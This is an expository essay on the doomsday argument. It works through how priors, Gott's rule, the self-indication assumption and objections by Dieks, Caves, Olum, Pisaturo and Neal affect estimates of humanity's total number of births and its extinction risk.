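If N people are ever born, the likelihood of our birth rank is 1/N when N is large enough to include us, and zero otherwise. The likelihood is therefore greatest when N is as small as possible, so that the latest birth is also the last. Sober makes the same point about dates, arguing that the sooner doomsday comes, the more probable it is that we would find ourselves alive now.

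An end in the present therefore ranks highest here, as it does under a constant hazard, and this remains true as time passes. A Cro-Magnon who understood the argument would have found that the likelihood favoured an end in the Stone Age. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of his book, Bostrom accepts that this prediction would have failed but replies that a method can mislead a few people and still be right for most. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, 90% of them will be right.

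In the doomsday argument, the present has the highest likelihood as the time of doom, whereas under a constant hazard it has the highest probability. Even an absurd hypothesis can have a high likelihood. In Sober's example, you hear noises in the attic. If gremlins are bowling up there, noises are certain, so the gremlin hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, but few people would think it probable.

Mark Greenberg, who reviewed Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, about 100 healthy ones will test positive and only one person will be ill, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 1 in 101 chance of having the disease. Many people, including many doctors, think that such a person probably has it. A positive result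 multiplies the odds of illness by about 100, but the prior of 1 in 10,000 is so low that illness remains unlikely.

Greenberg also points out that our rank favours a small total because any particular rank we could have under either total is more probable under the smaller one. This corrects a common explanation, often given by Leslie, that a long future would make us "exceptionally early". Suppose that an urn contains either 20 names or 40, and yours is the twentieth drawn. Twentieth is in the middle of 40, yet the draw doubles the odds that there were only 20 names, because that position is twice as probable with 20 as with 40. In the same way, our rank favours a total of 60 billion over 120 billion by two to one, although we would be exactly halfway through the larger total.

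Bradley and Fitelson (2003), in *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation*, separate the part of the argument that needs a prior from the part that doesn't. If at most three people will ever live and you learn that you are the second, the total must be two or three. With equal priors, the posterior is 60% for two and 40% for three, so the earliest possible end is the most probable. But if a total of three had been twice as probable as two beforehand, it would remain more probable, at 57% to 43%.

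Whatever the priors, learning your rank raises the probability of a total of two by a larger factor than that of a total of three. Bradley and Fitelson point out that this holds even if the likelihood isn't exactly 1/N, as long as it falls when the total rises. The claim that our rank is evidence for early doom is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that early doom is probable.

### Priors over every possible total

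Nobody believes that the total must be either exactly 100 billion or exactly 100 trillion. If P(N) is a prior over all totals and r is our rank, then, as Kopf and colleagues show,

P(N | r) = c × P(N) / N, for N of at least r

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If P(N)/N falls as N grows, the most probable total is the present one. This is true of any prior that falls or stays level, and even of one that rises, provided it rises more slowly than N itself. If the prior rises faster than N, the peak lies in the future.

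A prior can also rise and then fall. Suppose two people both think the total is as likely to be above 10 trillion as below it. The first gives a probability of about two-thirds to totals between 3.3 and 30 trillion, and the second gives the same probability to a wider range, from 1 to 100 trillion. Both priors are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Once they take their birth rank into account, the first person's median falls to 3 trillion, and the most probable total is about 900 billion. The second person's median falls to about 265 billion, and the most probable total is the present total. The argument has much more effect on the second person, who was less sure beforehand.

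Schwarz considers a uniform prior, on which every total from 1 to 10^100 is equally probable. The posterior probability of a total N is then proportional to 1/N. A total of exactly 100 billion is still 1,000 times as probable as a total of exactly 100 trillion, but there are far more large totals than small ones. As Schwarz points out, the total is only about as likely to be exactly 100 billion as it is to be within 500 of 100 trillion, and it isn't obvious that this should disturb us.

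The present total is again the most probable, but this predicts very little. With a posterior proportional to 1/N, each tenfold range of totals has the same probability. There are about 89 such ranges between 60 billion and 10^100, so humanity has a 1.1% chance of ending before it reaches 600 billion births.

Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, concludes from the same calculation that the argument has no predictive power. Under a uniform prior, he finds that the total is as likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^12 as between 10^17 and 10^18, and he infers that we learn from our rank only that the total is at least that large. But the uniform prior alone makes the higher range a million times more probable, since it contains a million times as many totals. The two ranges end up equally probable because taking our rank into account multiplies the odds of the lower one by a million.

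Lampton is right that the prior largely determines the answer. He also thinks that, without any information about N, we must treat all totals as equally probable. If there is no largest total, this has the same problem as a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. If there is a largest total, a uniform prior puts 90% of the probability on totals within a factor of ten of it, which is a strong claim to make without any information.

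### Gott's rule and the vague prior

Gott's version of the argument does not seem to use a prior. If we come across something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of that lifetime has passed, which means its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. There is a 50% chance that its future will be between a third and three times as long as its past. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, so the 50% range for its remaining life was 2.7 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

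With 60 billion births so far, the 95% range is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births. But a prediction like this still needs a prior, and Kopf and colleagues report that Gott later said he had in mind the *vague prior*, in which P(N) is proportional to 1/N. This prior gives the same weight to every tenfold range, so a total between 60 and 600 billion is as probable as one between 600 billion and 6 trillion.

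Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, sets out the calculation. Multiplying the vague prior by the likelihood, which is also 1/N, gives something proportional to 1/N^2. For the probabilities to add up to 1, the posterior must be r/N^2. The chance that the total exceeds some number Z is then

P(N > Z) = ∫ r/N^2 dN = r/Z, with N running from Z to infinity

With 60 billion births so far, there is a 50% chance that the total will exceed 120 billion, a 5% chance that it will exceed 1.2 trillion and a 0.06% chance that it will exceed 100 trillion. The median number of future births equals the number so far, much as Laplace's rule gave a median future as long as the past.

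The vague prior gives equal probability to each of infinitely many tenfold ranges. These probabilities cannot add up to 1, so the prior is not a probability distribution, and *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* calls it a "template" for one. Many statisticians are willing to use such a prior because the posterior does add up to 1.

To turn births into years, Bostrom supposes in *The Doomsday Argument* that the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for about 80 years, which means 150 million births a year. Gott's rule then gives a 75% chance that humanity ends within 1,200 years.

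Bostrom's main objection to Gott's rule is that it ignores everything we know about a thing except its age. Someone whose gang has a truck full of explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to predict the monument's future from its age. Gott intends the rule for cases where we lack other data, but we have plenty of information about humanity's prospects.

Sober argues that the rule's successes are not very impressive, because its ranges are so wide. Checking its more specific predictions would be a better test. Gott also applied the rule to the Soviet Union, which was about 50 years old in 1969. If the rule is sound, about one in forty repressive regimes of that age should last more than another 1,950 years. Sober bets that the true proportion is far smaller.

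Gott put the chance that humanity will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because a colonised galaxy would probably contain at least a billion times as many people as have lived so far. Leslie also believed in the doomsday argument but, according to Bostrom, put the chance at 70%. His estimate was higher partly because he started from an assessment of actual threats. But he cannot have applied a likelihood ratio of a billion, because he would then have had to start with odds of more than two billion to one in favour of colonisation to end up at 70%.

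### When the argument makes a difference

The uniform and vague priors both belong to a family that Kopf and colleagues examine, in which P(N) is proportional to N^(−s) up to some maximum. The uniform prior has s = 0, the vague prior has s = 1, and higher values of s give more weight to small totals. The table shows the chance that the total exceeds 600 billion, ten times the births so far, if the maximum is 10^20. The middle column gives this chance after ruling out only totals below 60 billion, and the last column gives it after also applying the doomsday argument.

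| Prior | Without the argument | With the argument |
|---|---|---|
| s = −1 (rises in proportion to N) | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| s = 0 (uniform) | almost 100% | 89% |
| s = 1 (vague) | 89% | 10% |
| s = 2 | 10% | 1% |
| s = 3 | 1% | 0.1% |

The argument divides the prior by N, which adds 1 to s and is equivalent to moving down one row. With a uniform prior, a long future remains probable after this step, and with s = 2 or more, humanity probably ends early even without it. The argument therefore changes whether a long future is probable only for priors close to the vague one.

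Kopf and colleagues compare the average total instead, and conclude that predicting an early end requires the argument only if s is between 1 and 2. With the vague prior and a maximum of 10^20, the argument cuts the average total from about 5 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^12.

Kopf and colleagues also mention one way such a prior could arise. Suppose the number of births so far grows exponentially at rate g until a disaster with constant hazard rate h ends humanity. Growing from r births to Z takes ln(Z/r)/g years, so the chance of surviving that long is (r/Z)^(h/g). This corresponds to s = 1 + h/g, which is only slightly above 1 if the hazard rate is much smaller than the growth rate. They do not claim that the real prior has this form, and exponential growth cannot continue for long.

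Benétreau-Dupin finds it suspicious that Gott gets a prediction from apparent ignorance, and suggests representing ignorance with a family of priors that fall at different rates and accepting only the conclusions that all of them support. This removes Gott's prediction only if the family includes priors that fall more slowly than 1/N, because every prior with s = 1 or more gives at least a 95% chance that the total will stay below 20 times the births so far.

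### A forecast of 0.2% a year

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, uses the doomsday argument to forecast the risk for this century. He treats humanity as one of many civilisations of different sizes and imagines drawing one observer at random from all of them. The sizes follow a power law, but its exponent and the smallest possible size are unknown. The posterior for our own civilisation's total is about r/N^2, the same as Gott's, whatever prior we choose for the exponent. However, Simpson also needs a prior for the smallest size and uses one proportional to 1/size, so he still relies on a vague prior, but for the smallest size instead of our own total.

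Simpson assumes about 100 billion births so far, give or take a factor of three, and 140 million births a year from now on. He finds an extinction risk of roughly 0.2% a year over the century, a 13% chance of extinction by 2100, and an even chance of surviving about 700 more years. We can check the annual figure with the posterior r/N^2, which gives a chance of about 1/r that the next birth is the last. A year's 140 million births therefore carry a risk of 140 million divided by 100 billion, or 0.14%. Averaging over Simpson's range of ranks raises this to 0.17%. A rank of 60 billion would give 0.23%.

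A risk of 0.2% a year is about 1 in 180,000 a day, close to the average daily hazard implied by Ord's one in six for the century. But Simpson's figure does not depend on any evidence about particular dangers. It would be the same if nobody had invented nuclear weapons, provided that the same number of people had been born. If we have better information about the threats, we should use that instead of Simpson's figure.

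### Korb and Oliver against Bostrom

In 1998, Korb and Oliver published several objections to the doomsday argument in *Mind*, and Bostrom's replies rely heavily on the prior. One objection applies the argument to the reader's own life. If you number the minutes of your life from the moment you learn that the argument might apply to it, they say, then in the first minute you should expect to die before you finish reading their article.

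Bostrom replies that the argument only shifts a prior, and the prior probability of dying in the next half hour is extremely small. This is correct, but the likelihood ratio is very large here. Suppose a healthy 30-year-old has a 0.1% chance of dying this year, or about one in 18 million in the next half hour. A remaining life of 50 years is nearly 900,000 times as long as one of 30 minutes, so the argument would raise the chance of dying within half an hour to about 5%. The 30-year-old still should not expect to die in that time, but a 5% chance is absurdly high.

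Bostrom therefore needs his second reply, that we already know how long other people live. Everyone who reads the article has exactly one first minute, whether they die half an hour or 50 years later, so a reader in that minute has only the ordinary chance of dying soon. We have no records of how long other civilisations last, so we can't use this reply in the same way against the doomsday argument for humanity.

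Korb and Oliver object that the argument has a "lousy" track record. If each person in a population of 1,000 predicts that the total will be at most twice their own rank, 501 are right and 499 are wrong. Bostrom answers that they chose a prediction doomsayers would accept only at even odds, so it is bound to be right only about half the time. If people instead predict a total of at most three times their rank, 667 are right, and if they predict at most thirty times, 967 are right.

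Korb and Oliver also argue that a sample of one is "catastrophically" small, so the prior will always dominate. Bostrom counters with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. If a ball drawn from one of them is number 7, the chance that it came from the smaller urn rises from 50% to 99.999%.

A single observation can also have a modest effect. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine Alice, who was born in Wales but has lived her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about the sizes of countries. If she considers every possible division of people between Wales and the United States equally probable, her birth in Wales raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. For anyone who has seen population figures, her birth makes practically no difference.

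Finally, Korb and Oliver claim that the shift towards early doom shrinks if we consider a wider range of totals. In their example, the total is equally likely to be any whole number of billions up to 2,048, and we are the 60 billionth human. The average total after applying the argument is the number of remaining possibilities, 1,989, divided by the sum of 1/N from N = 60 to N = 2,048, which is 3.539. This gives 562 billion, as they calculated.

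Bostrom gives the average before applying the argument as 994 billion, and says that the argument reduces it by over 43%. The 994 billion appears to be a mistake. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* subtracts 60 from 2,048 and halves the result, which gives half the width of the range instead of its midpoint. The midpoint is 1,054 billion, so the reduction is 47%, which slightly strengthens Bostrom's case.

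If we raise the upper limit a thousandfold, to 2,048 trillion, the doomsday argument lowers the average total from 1,024 trillion to 196 trillion, a reduction of 81%. A wider range postpones the expected end, as Korb and Oliver say, but it also makes the proportional shift larger. Bostrom also considers their uniform prior highly implausible, because it gives the same probability to a total between 100 and 500 billion as to any equally wide range near the upper limit, however high we set that limit.

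Changing the prior is not always a reasonable way to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion. Schwarz describes a device that will destroy humanity if a particular digit of a physical constant, which nobody has been able to measure, is even, and will ensure that humanity survives on many planets for millions of years if it is odd. These are the only two possibilities, and it is reasonable to give each a prior of 50%. Yet if we apply the argument to our birth rank, we must conclude that the digit is almost certainly even and that the device will destroy us. Anyone who finds this conclusion unreasonable has to look for the fault in the self-sampling assumption or in how the calculation uses our birth rank.

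## Whether the prior already contains the evidence

The error may also be in the prior. Leslie's 5% is the estimate of someone who knows that they live in an age of nuclear weapons, after about 60 billion births. The doomsday calculation needs the probability that person would give before knowing their birth rank. If that probability isn't 5%, using 5% as the prior counts the same evidence twice.

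### Future births and total births

Pisaturo (2009) argues in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* that the doomsday argument rests on confusing how much longer humanity will last with how long it will last in total. A later LessWrong post by Pisaturo, *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, illustrates this with Leslie's figures. Leslie considers the risk of doom within the next 150 years, or roughly 20 billion births. About 60 billion people have already been born, so doom after another 20 billion births would bring the total to 80 billion. Leslie therefore uses the probability of 20 billion *future* births as the prior probability of 80 billion *total* births.

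But you have to know your birth rank to add the 60 billion. Suppose you don't know whether you are the 10 billionth human or the 60 billionth, and you think there is a 5% chance that only 20 billion more people will be born. That 5% applies to a total of 30 billion if you are the 10 billionth, and 80 billion if you are the 60 billionth. Pisaturo finds the same mistake in Bostrom's version, which uses totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion but bases their probabilities on future dangers.

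Let F be the number of future births and r your birth rank, so that the total N is r + F. A study of nuclear war or engineered diseases gives probabilities for F. If those probabilities don't depend on r, learning r turns each value of F into a total without changing its probability, so the doomsday shift doesn't occur. For example, if r is 60 billion, a 5% chance of 20 billion more births becomes a 5% chance of 80 billion births in total.

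A defender of the argument can reply that this takes for granted that rank and future are independent, which is generally false under the self-sampling assumption. Pisaturo rejects that assumption too, because it fits only certain patterns of risk. His first charge therefore shows that Leslie's 5% is not the probability the formula requires, but it doesn't establish what the right prior would be.

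### Forgetting the date

Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, argues that our ordinary estimates already reflect our place in history. We can apply a forecast of catastrophe to ourselves only because we know that we live before it would happen. If we forgot the date, we would have to consider that we might live long after the catastrophe was due, in which case humanity evidently survived. Early doom should then seem much less probable.

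We can work out how much less using Bostrom's two totals. People are "early" if they are among the first 200 billion. If the total is 200 billion, everyone is early, and if it is 200 trillion, only one person in a thousand is. Learning that you are early therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000. If people who know they are early, and have studied the threats, put the smaller total at 5% (odds of 1 to 19), then their odds before they knew they were early should have been 1 to 19,000, or about 0.005%. Relearning that they are early brings the probability back to 5%.

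This reconstruction uses the same likelihoods as the doomsday argument and changes only the prior. Dieks concludes that the argument is about shifts in probability, and that we can learn what the probabilities are only from experience. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Probability of Doom* (2001), Dieks called the argument "formally valid, but ineffective".

Bostrom holds that choosing a prior poses no special problem for people who believe in the doomsday argument, because they start from the same assessment of threats as everyone else. They then adjust it for how early in human history they live. Dieks objects that the shared assessment already includes this information. The disagreement is about whether a figure like 5% is the chance that a species like ours ends early, as judged by someone who doesn't know where in its history they live. The people who produce such figures do know,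 and they use that knowledge whenever they assume that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

Dieks compares this with the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes without knowing the day, "halfers" say she should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, since only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. If she then learns that it is Monday, the probability of heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2 for thirders, and from 1/2 to 2/3 in the usual halfer calculation.

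Learning that it is Monday corresponds to learning that we live early. Dieks argues that thirders should find the doomsday argument ineffective, that halfers should accept that doom is imminent, and that the halfers are wrong. The experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. A halfer who knew it was Monday would then believe that a fair coin, not yet tossed, had a 2/3 chance of landing heads, which is one reason to side with the thirders.

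### Gott's rule and typical lifetimes

Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's rule involves the same kind of double counting. If you know how long things of a certain kind usually last, you already have a view about how much longer one will last at any given age. Learning its age rules out the shorter lifetimes but gives you no reason to change the relative probabilities of the rest. For example, if you know that a film lasts two hours and learn that it began 90 minutes ago, you can tell that it has 30 minutes left. Gott's rule would give it an even chance of running for at least another 90 minutes.

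Let w(T) be the prior for the total lifetime T. The usual derivation of Gott's rule multiplies this by 1/T, the likelihood of finding the thing at its present age. Caves points out that we are considering something we found *in progress*, and things that last longer are in progress for more of the time. A play that runs for ten years is ten times as likely to be on when you visit as one that runs for a year. This adds a factor of T:

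[T × w(T)] × [1/T] = w(T), for T at least as long as the present age

After this correction, Gott's predictions follow only if w(T) is proportional to 1/T^2, a prior with no typical lifetime built in. Caves accepts the rule when we can't identify any relevant time scale. We can identify one for human lives, and there the rule gives absurd results, such as a 2.5% chance that a one-month-old baby will die within a day and an even chance that a 60-year-old will reach 120.

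In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance, so he would gain $3,000 on average from the six bets. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by 2008, before any had doubled its age. Caves agrees that the rule works for a randomly picked dog, since about half the dogs in such a sample will be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't give any particular old dog an even chance of doubling its age.

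Olum makes the same correction for a radioactive nucleus, which has a constant hazard. Suppose we find one whose age is a tenth of the average lifetime for its kind. Its median remaining life is 0.69 average lifetimes, as it would be at any other age. Without the factor of T, we would get only 0.20.

Gott's rule did fairly well on Broadway shows because the distribution of their longer running times is close to the 1/T^2 that the rule needs. Olum looked up the shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that, beyond a run of about 100 days, the distribution falls roughly as 1/T^1.7. The rule therefore gives reasonable answers for most long-running shows.

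Bostrom complains in his *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, an annotated list of papers, that Caves seems unaware of the Carter-Leslie version of the argument. He writes that the interesting problems begin when the rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. A longer human future contains more humans, whereas a dog's lifespan doesn't affect how many people might be wondering about its age.

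### Counting your own existence

Olum thinks the missing factor belongs in the human case too. The self-indication assumption treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, and it weights each one in proportion to their number. In the simplest case, where the only observers are human, there are two steps:

P(N | you exist) ∝ N × P(N)

P(N | you exist with rank r) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N), for N of at least r

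(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) The first step favours large totals, and the second favours small ones by exactly the same amount. The table compares totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, showing the probability of the smaller one at each stage for three starting estimates.

| Stage | Estimate of 50% | Estimate of 5% | Estimate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 50% | 5% | 1 in a million |
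| After counting your existence | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1 in a billion |
| After learning your birth rank | 50% | 5% | 1 in a million |

The 5% column matches Dieks's reasoning, but Olum explains the 5% differently. Dieks treats it as the estimate of someone who knows the date, and works backwards to what they should estimate without knowing it, while for Olum it is the estimate of someone who has not yet considered that they exist.

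Whether existence should count in this way is controversial. Olum imagines that God tosses a fair coin, creating ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would start with a probability of 1/2 for heads and raise it to 99% after learning the room number. Olum would start with a probability of 99% for tails, because a thousand possible people would be correct in believing tails and only ten would be correct in believing heads. After learning the low room number, Olum would return to 1/2.

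Olum compares two ways of running this as a laboratory experiment. In one, the experimenter draws ten or a thousand subjects at random from a large pool. Being chosen is then evidence for tails, and everyone agrees that after seeing a low room number you should return to a probability of 1/2. In the other, the experimenter guarantees you a place whatever the coin shows, so your presence is no evidence about the coin and the low number favours heads. Olum argues that creation is like the random draw because everybody in the rooms can reason in the same way, but if the coin lands tails, at most ten of the thousand could have had a guaranteed place, since heads would have left room for only ten. To apply the second version to yourself, you have to suppose that God was bound to create you in particular.

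In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies that we should think of ourselves as drawn from the people who actually exist, not from everyone who might have existed. The self-indication assumption would be right if a messenger had picked a possible person at random and then checked whether that person existed. But the messenger could have found that the person did not exist, whereas you could never have discovered this about yourself.

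### A universe with other civilisations

Bostrom does accept the cancellation in one situation. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million small civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each. You don't know which kind humanity is. You study the threats it faces and put the chance that it is a small one at 5%.

Next, you take into account that you are human. If humanity is large, it contains 1,000 times as many of the universe's people as it would if it were small, so a randomly chosen person is 1,000 times as likely to be human. This lowers the odds that humanity is small from 1:19 to 1:19,000. Finally, you take into account that you are among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain if humanity is small and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it is large, so the odds return to 1:19. The two updates cancel because each small civilisation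 contains as many early people as each large one.

Bostrom calls the people in the other civilisations *outsiders*, and thinks that the doomsday argument goes wrong if we leave out people who belong in the reference class. The argument still works if we only suspect that other civilisations exist and don't know what fraction of them are small. Our early position would then be evidence that small civilisations are more common than we thought, which would make ours more likely to be small.

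Olum finds it strange that humanity's prospects should depend on aliens too remote ever to affect us. Bostrom answers that the aliens do not change the physical chance of a disaster, only what it is reasonable to believe about it, and that beliefs about distant places often bear on beliefs about nearby ones. This answers Olum's objection, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning still needs a view about life elsewhere in the universe to settle the size of the doomsday shift.

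### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to the self-indication assumption is a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which they consider equally plausible. Both imply a finite universe, but the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely.

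The philosopher's reasoning is just the first step of the cancellation, and here there seems to be no second step to undo it. We don't know our rank among all the observers in the universe, so we can't use it to shift the odds back. Bostrom adds that if we gave any probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers, the self-indication assumption would make us certain of it. He regards the cancellation as perhaps the best argument for the assumption, but thinks that adopting the assumption for that reason would beg the question.

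Olum would agree with the philosopher if the two theories were equally plausible beforehand. But he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the number of observers it posits. Otherwise a crank could win any argument by claiming that every planet has an enormous number of invisible copies. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, objects that this changes the story, in which the physicists have no preference between the theories.

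Monton argues that we can shift the odds back without knowing our birth rank. We can use any sufficiently specific fact about ourselves, provided that both theories predict the same number of people it is true of. Monton's example is being alone in a particular house in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute on 9 April 2002. If both theories agree that there is one such person, the chance that it is you is 1 divided by the number of observers. This favours the smaller universe by a factor of a trillion and restores the physicists' original odds. Darren Bradley defended Bostrom against this argument in a 2005 paper.

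Olum's argument for the original estimate relies on the self-indication assumption, so the presumptuous philosopher is a problem for it. Dieks's argument avoids this problem, because someone can reject the assumption and still hold that a forecaster's 5% already reflects the date.

### Using everything you remember

The statistician Radford Neal wants to avoid both assumptions. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, he proposes using all your evidence, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists". The method is "non-indexical" because it leaves out the fact that this person is *you*.

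In the doomsday case, human history up to now is the same whether the total number of people turns out to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. The extra people in a long future would remember living in later centuries, so none of them could have your memories. The probability that someone with your memories exists is the same on both hypotheses, so the ordinary estimate doesn't change. Neal's method also doesn't require deciding who counts as an observer "of your kind".

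Neal's method usually gives the same results as combining the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, so it also faces the presumptuous philosopher problem. It favours theories with more people because they make it more likely that someone has your memories. If two theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers fill it, Neal thinks it is correct to favour the one with the higher density. If they differ in the size of the universe, he doesn't think the thought experiment supports any clear conclusion.

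Brewer and colleagues took their inspiration from Neal's paper but disagree with it. Their method, *full indexical conditioning*, has a reasoner called Alice consider both that someone with her memories exists and that she is the one "selected" from all the observers. If ε is the tiny probability that the person with Alice's birth rank has all her other characteristics, then

P(Alice exists and is selected | N) = ε × (1/N), for N of at least r

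Neal's method gives only the factor ε, which is the same for every N and so cancels when comparing different values of N. The selection step reintroduces the factor 1/N from the doomsday argument.

Brewer and colleagues add this step to keep Alice from drawing a strong conclusion about how common life is from her existence alone. Suppose her prior gives equal weight to each tenfold range of the probability that life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's method, her existence would make her 99.9% sure that this probability is above one in a thousand. With the selection step, she learns only that observers can't be so improbable that none would be likely to exist anywhere.

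They describe the effect on N as mild and say that it shifts a strong prior less. That is true of a prior concentrated on a narrow range of totals, because 1/N hardly varies across that range. It is misleading when the possible totals are 200 billion and 200 trillion, because the evidence then favors the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, however confident Alice was beforehand. By their own method, this factor would fall to almost 1 if Alice counted herself among a known population of aliens far larger than any possible human total, since adding or removing trillions of humans would barely change the number of observers.

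Their formula does not resolve Dieks's objection either. Alice remembers roughly when she was born, so she has to multiply the likelihood by a prior that doesn't use her place in history. If she uses a forecast that already relies on the date, she counts the date twice.

### When the estimate is already very small

Suppose someone has studied the threats and puts the chance of the smaller total at one in a million. According to Dieks, Olum and Neal, the chance is still one in a million after that person considers their own place in history. Bostrom's calculation gives the same answer if the person knows how many other civilisations are small and how many are large. The same reasoning would leave an estimate of 40% at 40%, so it is not a reason for optimism.

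If people accept the doomsday argument and treat one in a million as a prior that ignores their birth rank, the chance of doom soon rises to 0.1%, or to almost 100% if the larger possible total of humans is a billion times the smaller one. Full indexical conditioning gives the same results from the same prior. Northcott (2016), in *A dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, describes a case where he thinks the argument either commits us to believing in miracles or is irrelevant.

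A person who isn't sure which side is right can't ignore the doomsday argument just because their estimate of the risk is small. Suppose they give the argument a 10% chance of being sound and the cancellation a 90% chance, and average the two answers using those weights. If the totals differ by a factor of 1,000, their estimate rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000. If the totals differ by a factor of a billion, it rises to about 10%, and nearly all of that comes from their doubt about the reasoning rather than from any known danger.

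## Whether our place in history matters when the risk is known

Suppose we know for certain that humanity faces a one-in-a-million chance of doom every day. Our birth rank can't change our estimate of that risk, since we already know it. But the doomsday argument is about how many humans there will ever be, and we still don't know that, because it depends on how long we happen to survive.

Say that 60 billion people have lived so far (r), that births continue at 140 million a year, or about 383,000 a day (b), and that the daily hazard is p. If doom comes t days from now, the total will be about r + bt. The self-sampling assumption multiplies the probability of each date by 1 divided by this total:

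P(doom t days from now | our rank) ∝ p(1 − p)^t × 1/(r + bt)

Both parts shrink as t grows, so today is still the most likely day. But the probability of doom today rises from one in a million to 3.8 in a million. With a known hazard of one in a billion, it rises to about 1 in 1.3 million, 780 times the original probability.

This conclusion is odd if we already knew the chance exactly. Someone who knows that a die is fair doesn't normally revise the chance of a six after learning how many people lived before them.

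### Gaps between asteroids

Pisaturo, who accused Leslie of confusing future births with total births, has a second objection, which concerns the self-sampling assumption itself. Imagine a planet where an asteroid strikes with probability q each year. Its inhabitants live in a quiet gap of N years between two strikes, and they want to know how likely it is that the present is year Y of the gap. For that to be so, an asteroid must have struck just before the gap, the Y years up to and including this one must have been quiet, the remaining N − Y years must be quiet too, and then another asteroid must strike:

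q × (1 − q)^Y × (1 − q)^(N − Y) × q = q^2 (1 − q)^N

The result does not depend on Y, so every position in the gap has the same probability, 1/N. This is the self-sampling assumption applied to years instead of people.

No doomsday shift follows, even though this seems to give the doomsday argument the premise it needs. The probability that the inhabitants live in a gap of N years is the sum over all N positions, or N × q^2 (1 − q)^N. The factor of N is the same correction that Caves made for long-running plays. If the inhabitants then learn that this is year Y, they multiply by 1/N, which cancels the factor of N. The probability of exactly F more quiet years is q(1 − q)^F, whatever Y is. With a known risk of 1% a year, the chance of a strike next year is 1% whether the last one was 50 or 5,000 years ago, because the process is memoryless.

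Nobody can measure the gap between asteroids before it ends. If the inhabitants did know its length, knowing their position in it would help a great deal. In year 900 of a 1,000-year gap, for example, they could expect the asteroid in a century.

Pisaturo then supposes that the species has just built an asteroid destroyer, which cuts the yearly risk from q to a much lower value s. The probability of being in year Y of a gap of N years is now proportional to

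q(1 − q)^Y × (1 − s)^(N − Y) s

If the risk is lower from now on, a quiet year was less likely in the past than it will be in the future, so most of the quiet years in a long gap probably lie ahead. If the risk drops now from 1% to 0.01% a year and the gap lasts 1,000 years, there is a 63% chance that the present is in its first hundred years. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chance is 10%. Pisaturo thinks the same reasoning applies to Leslie, who expects humanity to become far safer once it starts to spread through the galaxy. An early birth rank would then be unsurprising even if humanity has a long future, and the doomsday argument would exaggerate how strongly that rank favours an early end.

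In an online discussion of this argument, a commenter, Manfred, objected that Y stood for both the present year and the year in which the species built the destroyer. Changing Y changed both, so the formula showed only that a species is more likely to survive N years if it builds its defences early. Manfred wanted to vary the present year while keeping the construction date fixed. Pisaturo replied that the present was fixed, and that varying Y meant varying how long ago the last asteroid struck. Pisaturo also changed the example so that the destroyer would be ready 150 years from now, as in Leslie's scenario, and early positions in a long gap are still more probable in that version.

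I think Manfred was right about the mathematics. Suppose every species builds its destroyer in the 300th year after a strike. A gap of 1,000 years then always consists of about 300 dangerous years and 700 safe ones, wherever the present falls, so all positions are equally likely again even though the risk has changed. So Pisaturo's claim that positions are equally likely only if the risk is constant is too strong. They stop being equally likely when we know how far the change is from us. Leslie's forecast includes that information, since it places the change about 150 years from now. Someone who makes such a forecast has already used their place in history, which was also Dieks's complaint.

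### Risk per day and risk per birth

In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, Pisaturo proposed an objective standard for choosing whether the doomsday argument should count people or time. Under this standard, we should count in whichever units carry equal risk, which means years if every year is equally dangerous and births if every birth is. Manfred denied that the risk of extinction settles the choice, and held that the right group to count depends on what we know about ourselves.

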